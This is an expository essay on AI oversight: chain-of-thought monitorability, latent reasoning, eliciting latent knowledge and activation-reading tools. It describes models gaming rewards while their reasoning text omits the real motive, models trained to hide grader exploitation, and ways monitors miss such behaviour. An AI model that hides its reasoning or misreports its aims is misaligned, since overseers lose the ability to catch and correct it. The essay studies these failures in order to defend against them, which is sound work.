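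Like Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 5 shows this tendency. Its system card, quoted in the review *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, reports "some increase in illegible thinking" but generally nothing fully inscrutable. Anthropic has since replaced the June model with version 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) is dated September 1, so the June findings may not describe the models people use now.

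### A rare view of a model's intentions

Korbak and colleagues want developers to keep reasoning text readable because it may reveal what a model intends before it acts. Monitors have already caught models writing "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. An overseer could use such a warning to block the action, which is harder with only the finished result to go on.

Part of their argument rests on the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer sends information through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Information can return from a late layer to an early one only through a token the model has written. Suppose, as a simplification, that a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, then takes ten passes through the stack, so the model has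 to write at least nine tokens to carry the intermediate results.

A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to leave a trace in the text. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe harms, such as undetected sabotage, will probably require reasoning that long. They call this the "necessity" to think out loud. On easier tasks a model may only have a "propensity" to do so, which is a weaker basis for oversight because it can fade. Nobody knows how much of monitors' success so far depends on each.

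The argument about layers establishes only that the text contains information the model uses. People may not be able to read it, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, and a model could also write harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network. They present monitoring as an additional safety measure that will miss some misbehaviour.

Rewarding models for writing clearly could make their reasoning text more legible, but it could also teach them to write text that looks good regardless of what they are going to do. Because of this risk, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation for or against showing reasoning text to users. Users could report problems in it, but their access might put a company under pressure to make it look safe. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the text for legibility and for how much of the reasoning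 it covers, but advises against using these scores as a training objective. Developers can also accidentally reward models for how their reasoning text looks. Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had exposed the reasoning text of Mythos 5 to such training in a small fraction of episodes.

Developers must weigh the risk that the text will drift if left alone against the risk that shaping it will make it tidier but less informative. Korbak and colleagues suggest measuring monitorability throughout training and considering going back to an earlier version of the model if it falls. They would also accept a small loss of monitorability if training directly on the reasoning made a model much safer.

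### Traces that help without describing the problem

Other researchers argue that reasoning text exists to improve the model's answers and need not mean anything to people. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes, because a program can check every line of reasoning about them. They trained small networks from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first.

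Each line of the trace records a cell's position, its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. The estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal. For example, if a cell at (3, 4) is five steps from the start and the goal is at (8, 6), the estimate is 5 + 2 = 7 and the line is "create 3 4 c5 c7". The checking program can detect whether a trace goes through a wall or skips a step.

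The researchers then trained other networks on swapped traces, in which each maze came with the right path but the search record of a different maze. The first test below used the same kind of maze as in training, and the second used open, cave-like mazes.

| Training examples | Familiar mazes solved | Cave-like mazes solved | Valid traces among correct answers, familiar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
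| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% | No traces |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces and correct paths | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

The gap was larger in a second set of networks, trained on less regular mazes. In that set, the network trained on swapped traces solved 95.4% of the cave-like mazes, compared with 62.1% for the network trained on correct traces. Reinforcement learning on answers then raised the first set's swapped-trace network to 99.5% on familiar mazes, but still none of its correct answers came with a valid trace.

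Networks therefore gained a great deal from writing a trace first, even if the trace was about a different maze. But the training traces had to be consistent, since accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only a small share of them and recovered as the share approached 100%. Networks trained only on correct traces also produced wrong ones. On mazes somewhat harder than those in training, only about half of the correct answers came with a valid trace.

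*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to think about such results by distinguishing the tokens, which carry the state of a calculation from one step to the next, from what they say when read as English. The tokens can carry that state even if the English reading is wrong. A swapped trace is an extreme case, because a person who saw it without the maze would read it as a record of a search and find nothing wrong with it.

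The maze networks had never learned a human language, so they lacked the tendency that keeps a large model's text close to English. Valmeekam and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting largely consistent results from an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the same traces. But they created the mismatch themselves by shuffling the data. The experiment therefore shows that useful text can be meaningless, but not how often ordinary training makes it so.

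Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what reasoning text helps models with what people find clear. They fine-tuned four small language models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. The training examples contained one of four kinds of text: reasoning from DeepSeek's model R1, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation of it written afterwards, or a short, correct derivation generated by an algorithm. The raw R1 text gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the correct derivations were among the least helpful.

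A hundred people then rated five examples each, with 25 people assigned to each kind of text. The R1 text scored about 3.4 out of 5 for qualities such as being easy to follow, while the correct derivations scored about 4.8. Readers of the R1 text rated the mental demand at 4.65 out of 5, about twice the rating from readers of the derivations. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning text only to improve performance and produce separate explanations for users.

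This is sound advice for someone who wants to know why an answer is right, but an overseer who worries about what the model will do next has different needs. R1's text was long and meandering, but it was in English, and a monitor can read dozens of pages. The study measured how people felt about the text and did not test whether it helped them predict anything. An explanation written afterwards may be pleasant to read but omit a statement of intent like "Let's hack".

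*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) calls it ironic that researchers who realise the text may have no interpretable meaning are begging companies to preserve some. But it is consistent to believe that readable text is not guaranteed and that it is worth keeping where it exists. Researchers still dispute how well the text of real models predicts their behaviour. A trace with logical errors is good enough for a monitor if it reveals a harmful plan, whereas one of the swapped maze traces would be useless.

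### Does illegible reasoning do any work?

If gibberish helped models think, keeping their reasoning readable would lower their performance, and competition would push developers to give up readability. Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed to support this worry. It reported that R1 often wrote illegible reasoning, and that accuracy fell when models had to answer using only the readable parts of their reasoning.

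The R1 result has not held up well. Jose used a copy of R1 hosted by Targon. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, repeated the experiment on a copy hosted by Novita. In both experiments, R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

| Host | Average illegibility | Share scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
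|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The more legible copy also gave better answers, so the gibberish probably came from a badly configured copy. Of the 60 most illegible responses in the original data, 42 led to wrong answers. Jose found the new evidence "pretty convincing" and agreed that the paper did not adequately support some of its claims.

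Jose still thinks the models benefited somewhat from their illegible passages. Their accuracy dropped when those passages were removed, which supports this view but doesn't show that gibberish works better than English. Deleting a passage also deletes any intermediate results in it, and the model might have reached the same results in plain words. When Jose sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions, legible and illegible reasoning did about equally well overall. Writing readable text therefore seems to have reduced performance little, if at all, for the models in this test.

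A faulty host can't explain the strange text in the card puzzle, because Anthropic was training its own model. We also can't tell from R1 whether compression helped there. A player who has to remember which cards block which others may well work faster with "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL" than with a sentence, but the skulls and the scream probably weren't efficient.

### Reasoning without text

Developers could also let a model do some or all of its reasoning without writing it down. In latent reasoning, the model feeds vectors of numbers back into itself instead of words, or along with them. An ordinary model reduces the result of each step to a single token, which can carry at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. According to Turing Post's July 2026 newsletter article *Latent reasoning*, this approach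 could reduce costs and improve planning but would make the reasoning much harder to inspect.

It would also undo the argument about layers. If the 100-layer network could pass vectors from the end of its stack back to the beginning, it could complete all 1,000 steps without writing any text. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a measure called "opaque serial depth" for how many steps in a row a system can perform before it has to put anything into readable form. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops the measure further, and Redwood wants AI companies to disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures may allow. A regulator or customer could use such a figure to judge how much reasoning could go unseen, without understanding any of the model's concepts. They could not use it to find out what the reasoning was about.

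DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, is a test case for reasoning outside human language. It is a text diffusion model, so it drafts many words at once and revises them over several passes. It also carries vectors from one pass to the next, so some of its reasoning could in principle never appear in words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* summarizes the researchers' own audit, which found a way to compress these vectors into tokens that people can interpret. A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, supports the audit's conclusion that the model remains highly monitorable, but also reports cases where models can learn to use information in the vectors.

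This is encouraging for models that first learn from text, which is an efficient way to build them. The follow-up warns that other designs might behave differently, because a model that learned to reason in vectors from the beginning would have been under less pressure to organise its reasoning around words.

Ordinary models may also need less text, because they can do more within a single pass through their layers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) observes that recent progress of this kind already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 could often complete test tasks without any reasoning text. A model that needs less reasoning text can become harder to oversee, even if the text it does write is clear.

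### Readable text that leaves out the reason

*Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes text that lacks the relevant information from text that contains it in a form nobody can follow. It adds that a monitor can misjudge even a clear statement. In the card puzzle, the information is present but hard to follow. Missing information is a more serious problem, because neither a glossary nor a better monitor can recover it.

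Yan and Hewitt produced this failure without giving the models a reason to hide anything. They trained three language models with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model was told to compare two responses that people had liked equally, and it earned more for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the prompt asked for correct code, but the model earned a reward only if its code failed at least one test and passed at least one other.

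After training, the models did what the reward favoured in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. Their reasoning text was still mostly about the instructions. For example, a model would reason in plain English about staying within the word limit and then write up to three times as much. A monitor given the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases.

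One of the paper's scores shows how uninformative the text was. The score multiplies the share of wrongly trained models' responses that the monitor flags by the share of correctly trained models' responses that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flagged half of all responses at random would score about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual monitor averaged 0.17 because it nearly always accepted the text as accurate.

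The text was readable and used familiar concepts, such as a word limit, but those concepts did not determine the output. The same gap can appear in a widely used model. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5, it found cases where the model stopped a task early and its internal activity represented the reason as fatigue or a shortage of tokens, though its text mentioned neither. The internal activity also sometimes represented how a grader would score the work, which the model almost never wrote down.

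Reading the reasoning text is still useful. The three tasks were simple enough for a model to learn the rewarded behaviour without reasoning in words, so they tested whether a model tends to think out loud, not whether it needs to. Shah and Farquhar (2026) said in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind had helped move the field away from beliefs such as the idea that chain of thought is "often unfaithful". A worrying sentence in the text is still good reason to stop an agent and look more closely, but a reassuring one is much weaker evidence, particularly on tasks the model could do without writing anything.

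Developers can make the text more informative. Yan and Hewitt collected responses with high and low rewards from the training run, asked a language model to describe what the reward seemed to favour, and put this description in the prompt during training. The real criterion began to appear in the models' reasoning, as in "We need to produce buggy solution", and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method doesn't require advance knowledge of the flaw, but it does require training records, which normally only the developer has. Customers have to judge the finished model by its output, which is easy when checking a word limit but much harder when checking code that passes most of its tests.

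## The diamond in the vault: asking a system what it knows

If a model's text leaves out the reason for its behaviour, an overseer can try to get that information from inside the network. Researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report something it uses in its calculations but does not state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a thought experiment about a diamond.

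The SmartVault is a building full of sensors, locks and other devices that protect the diamond. It is too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

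Suppose a plan lets a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The video still looks good to the owner, who sees a diamond on a pedestal. But the predictor can forecast this video reliably only if it takes the picture into account, so its internal model must somehow record that the camera no longer shows the room. In this limited sense, the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone.

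The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues consider this sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera. She would then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

The owner could also ask the system questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers could add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, that answers these questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They would train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully when people are unsure.

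Training could produce a direct translator, which expresses the contents of the predictor's internal model in human terms. For example, if that model represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. But training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

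Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, and people can judge the outcome of 990 of them. The reporters answer the question about the diamond as follows:

| What happens | Plans | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and people can tell | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond goes, and people can tell | 390 | No | No |
| The diamond goes, but the camera still shows it | 10 | No | Yes |

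Developers have reliable answers only for the 990 plans that people can judge, and both reporters get all of these right, so more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them. The human simulator answers correctly for 99% of the 1,000 plans but misses every hidden theft.

The owner's risk may be much higher than 1%. If she approves every plan that gets a "yes" from the human simulator, she approves 610 plans, ten of which lose the diamond. A random choice among them would fail 1.6% of the time. But the system searches for the plan with the best-looking video, and a picture of a diamond may look good more reliably than a real room that thieves might enter. The search could therefore favour the ten bad plans.

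Mistakes in the training data would make the problem worse. If people mislabel five of the 990 plans in a predictable way, training would favour the human simulator, which can match all 990 labels, over the direct translator, which matches only 985.

### Attempts to separate them

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would reliably produce the direct translator. They treated the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject a method, because the researchers want one that still works when AI systems outperform people.

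One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then train the reporter on the operator's account of what happened. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an extremely careful viewer who checks for every trick a person could invent. The second reporter would still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody understands.

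Another approach is to reward simplicity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator only needs to find a few concepts in the predictor. But translation can get more complicated as the predictor does, while the human model stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator may be the simpler of the two.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, later held a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes an honourable mention that uses pairs of worlds with identical camera views, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter might learn to react to some other difference between the two worlds, unrelated to the diamond.

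*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. It trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, tells it which kind it faces, and then asks for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would want. In the vault, this would mean training the reporter on the judgments of careless and careful viewers and hoping it extends the pattern to a viewer who misses nothing. Such an extension is plausible if better viewers differ from worse ones in a regular way, but no training example shows what the perfect viewer would say about the ten hidden thefts.

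### The answers an owner needs

The owner doesn't need everything in the predictor's internal model translated. The vault may use physics she will never learn, but that need not matter if she gets true answers about whether the diamond is in the room and whether the camera shows what is really there. The camera question is especially useful because it covers kinds of tampering she has never thought of.

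Christiano and colleagues call this "narrow" elicitation. It is limited to questions that already mean something to the person asking and would have a clear answer for anyone who understood the situation. They would even accept "it happened by chance" as an explanation of events beyond human understanding. But the system must not give the ordinary explanation, that the diamond looks the same as yesterday because nobody has touched it, when that explanation is false.

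A system can sometimes give useful answers even in terms of a mistaken human concept. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the system's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because they infected one another, the system should say that miasma was present, since people use that word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If a poisoner made them ill, it should say there was no miasma. The authors admit that the boundaries here are fuzzy and would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure.

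"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow elicitation may be enough even for very powerful systems. People could use it to make sure they remain safe and free from tampering, and leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. This approach assumes that a system can keep people safe fairly easily while pursuing complex plans, and that people won't end up somewhere bad through a series of small errors as they change. It also protects only what someone asks about, so true answers about the diamond would not have saved the cleaning robot's vase.

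### When nothing in the system matches "diamond"

So far the predictor has had something like the concept of a diamond. In the harder version, its internal model may have no part that corresponds to one. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching such a model to human concepts. A system might represent only atoms where people see solid objects, or predict social trends without representing individual people. The researchers worry most about messier mismatches, where people would not recognise the system's groupings as abstractions at all.

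A related problem arises when an agent changes its own ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its model at all. Its goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis, and the agent cannot plan until it has translated the goal into its new ontology.

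In his worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

The method looks for a map φ from states in the new model to states in the old one. If U(x) is the value of old state x, the value of new state s is U(φ(s)), or the average of those values if φ gives several possible old states. The program chooses φ together with a second map in the opposite direction. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of a move there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it in the first model. The two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match.

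The best map from ten runs gave the matching cells and the first column of values below, apart from rounding. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc did not consider.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
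| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted the right-hand end still goes there, as most people would expect. An agent that wanted old cell 3 now goes to new cell 4. This is correct if its designer meant "one step from the right-hand end" but wrong if the designer meant "the third cell from the left". Both descriptions referred to the same cell in the old model, so that model could not be used to decide which one to keep.

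De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also needs both models written out as tables, which nobody has for a large neural network. The method could also fail in the vault. Suppose the old model has only "diamond present" and "diamond absent", while the new one adds "convincing fake present". If the camera shows the same thing for a diamond and a fake, and no action in the model tells them apart, the best match for the fake is "diamond present", so the map would make the same mistake as the human simulator.

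### The case for shared concepts

Some researchers expect such mismatches to be limited. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. Wentworth and David Lorell give a mathematical version in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a quantity that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions but may use different latents, and ask when one agent can be sure that its latents translate into the other's.

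In the simplest case, the observations have two parts, such as the images from two cameras. A natural latent satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, one part of the observations gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out the latent.

Suppose Alice can work out her latent from either camera, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent could still vary once Bob's was fixed, she could work out its value from one camera and so learn something new about the other, which mediation rules out. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's, and a translation exists. These conditions are also necessary for a general guarantee, and when they hold only approximately, so do the results.

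This helps with some ontological crises. Either of two samples from a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine its temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one sample give almost no further information about the other. Temperature is close to a natural latent, so the concept can survive a change in what physicists think atoms are.

The diamond is a harder case. When neither camera has been tampered with, "the diamond is present" meets both conditions, because either image is enough to tell whether it is there. But if a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of both cameras, the images can no longer establish whether the diamond is there. The guarantee then fails for exactly the ten plans that worry the owner, unless some other observation, such as the weight on the pedestal, still contains evidence of the theft.

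There are more general reasons for doubt. The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but people would want to question a superhuman system because it predicts things they can't. The theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it, and *Natural Latents* leaves the agents to work out which words refer to which latents. The paper doesn't prove that real learners will use natural latents, though it offers an intuitive argument that they often will, since a system with limited capacity benefits from compact summaries. But the Talking Heads agents never fully agreed on categories even though they watched the same board. Christiano and colleagues point out that large language models contain some structures people recognise and many they don't, and that this mismatch could get worse as the models surpass people.

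### Models that read other models

Researchers can now try a version of the vault owner's question on real systems. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take these numbers as input and answer questions about them in English. The training used about a million examples of fairly simple tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive or predicting the words before or after a passage.

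They then tested the oracles on models that withheld information. One set of models had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracles had to name the word using activations from conversations in which it did not appear.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs no questions. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description z. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards them for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small, on the theory that a good description should contain enough information to recover the original. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1.

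Researchers used this method to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often an automated auditor found the hidden motive without seeing the training data. The other results in this table come from *Activation Oracles*.

| What the reader had to uncover | Success with the new method | Best result with other interpretability tools |
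|---|---|---|
| A secret word | 21% | 4% |
| A hidden instruction that the model follows | 59% | 52% |
| A hidden motive | 12–15% | Under 3% |

These are real improvements, but an owner who relied on such a reader would still miss most secret words and most hidden motives. In one of the three secret-keeping tests in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle did worse than simply giving the model the start of a sentence, such as "The secret is", and letting it finish.

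### How to check an answer about hidden knowledge

Researchers could easily check answers about the secrets because they had put them there. Without a known answer to check against, a reader's answer may be only a guess from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier readers on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model averaged 64% whether it read activations or just the original text. A Ministral model averaged 61% with activations and 68% with the text. When the reader had facts that the other model lacked, it often used them to answer. This is close to the human simulator's error, since the answer reflects what an outsider would conclude and not what the system has recorded.

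Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, addressed this problem with questions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, answers poorly from text: a blogger's age group, the period of a book excerpt, and an essay writer's native language. The researchers knew the right answers and removed documents that gave them away. They worded each question 32 ways, and with almost every wording Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the document itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal information that is in the model but missing from its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so these questions would not be a useful test for it.

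Another of their tests is closer to the vault case. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete because information was missing, and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations mentioned "mock license records" or fake results. Honest transcripts produced such descriptions only about 1% of the time. At that rate, a reader checking the 1,000 vault plans would raise about ten false alarms, so even if the reader also caught all ten thefts, only half the alarms would be right. An owner who can open the vault to check could accept that.

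Researchers can also test a description by changing it. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt saying that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward, but descriptions of its activations did. The researchers edited the descriptions to mention a penalty instead, converted the change back into activations, and added it to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This suggests the description had captured something that affected the answer, although the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

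Good reconstruction alone is weaker evidence. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without describing it truthfully. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. The description still conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, which may be most of what the reconstructor needed.

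Lek and colleagues examined four readers that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge who saw only the readers' descriptions could answer classification questions about the source text 79–86% of the time, yet the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the descriptions' claims. That figure may overstate how often the readers were wrong about the model, because it includes claims that correctly report something the model inferred but the text did not state. Bazzani and Mossing made the claims more accurate by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

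Asking the same question several times can help an overseer decide which answers to trust. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases passed this filter. Out of 1,000 cases, the overseer would get a right answer in about 183, a wrong one in 11 and no answer in 806.

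Even accurate descriptions may not help an overseer predict what a system will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Agents that could consult activation readers predicted such effects no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

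These readers also have to put what they find into words, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable". For instance, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. If the vault's predictor represented the theft in this way, a reader could describe everything it was able to put into words without mentioning that the diamond was gone.

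## Chess ideas taught to grandmasters, and new words for machine concepts

Tools that read a network's activations have to describe what they find in existing human words. If no word fits, people can try to learn the machine's concept from examples, or add a new word for it to the vocabulary they share with the machine. Researchers have tried both, by teaching chess concepts to world champions and by adding new words to a language model.

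### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the result. A search procedure uses the network to explore many continuations before AlphaZero moves. AlphaZero is a good test of whether a system that learns only from winning and losing will develop human concepts.

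McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops, from the numbers inside the network. If z is the list of numbers at one layer, the probe computes w · z + b. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the network. The researchers took some concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 of their own. They also ran the probes on raw positions and on an untrained network, to check that the probes were not computing the concepts themselves.

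Many human concepts could be read from the trained network, often only after about 32,000 of its million training steps. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone, the value of each piece settled close to the one beginners learn. This is good evidence for convergence, since AlphaZero learned without human games or writing. But chess is a favourable case because people developed their chess concepts to win the same game under the same rules, whereas the cleaning robot and the owner of the vase had different goals.

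The match was also incomplete. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its network tracked Stockfish's measure of "threats" more closely at first and then less closely. The probe for Stockfish's overall score made some of its largest errors in 12 positions where it rated White too highly, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network accounts for such captures in advance because its search may stop in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its score doesn't need to account for them. The word "score" therefore stands for slightly different concepts in the two programs.

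Even copies of AlphaZero developed differently. Experts consider two of Black's replies in one common opening about equally good, but two training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave the other reply 86–89%. Most of the patterns that the researchers extracted from the network's later layers also had no explanation in human terms.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must affect what the network does with the concept. Probes test only the first condition, so researchers have to remove or change the part to test the second.

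### Finding a concept nobody has named

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their example of such knowledge is "move 37", which AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised commentators, and people still discuss it.

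The method assumes that AlphaZero has a reason for choosing one line of play over another, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. Such a direction is a concept vector. If v is the vector and z is the network's activity for a position, v · z is a score for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers looked for a vector whose score is at least as high at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected lines:

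minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

Here z⁺ₜ is the activity at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the activity at step t of a rejected line that branched off at step j. T is the length of the line, and T̃ is the last branching point considered, usually five steps before the end. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small favours vectors that are mostly zeros, and so simpler concepts. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

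A vector made entirely of zeros satisfies this formula as it stands, so a usable version also has to rule that out, for instance by requiring a gap of at least 1 between the scores. Suppose a tiny network has only three internal numbers and the search produces these two comparisons:

| Step | Activity in chosen line | Activity in rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1, 2) | (3, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
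| 2 | (6, 4, 1) | (4, 3, 4) | (2, 1, −3) |

The smallest vector that gives a gap of 1 at both steps is (0.5, 0, 0). Only the first number is consistently higher in the chosen line, so the method treats it as the concept. The layer the researchers relied on most has 16,384 numbers, so many vectors could fit a few comparisons. Adding more rejected lines reduces the number of vectors that fit.

The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a test in which they pushed the network's activity along a vector for a known strategic theme. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme, and the most accurate vectors produced the largest improvement. This meets Freiesleben's demand for an effect on behaviour, at least for familiar concepts.

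### Filtering for concepts that are new and teachable

Most of the vectors were useless for teaching because they stood for concepts people already had or applied to only one position. To find promising ones, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the resulting vectors in two ways.

The researchers tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples until its move probabilities resembled the final version's, then tested it on examples it had not seen. This training improved the student's performance on the concept much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did, so the student had learned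 something more specific than good chess. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

To test for novelty, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and ran all of them through AlphaZero's network. They extracted a set of basic directions from each collection and measured how well k of these directions could reconstruct the concept vector:

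novelty = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

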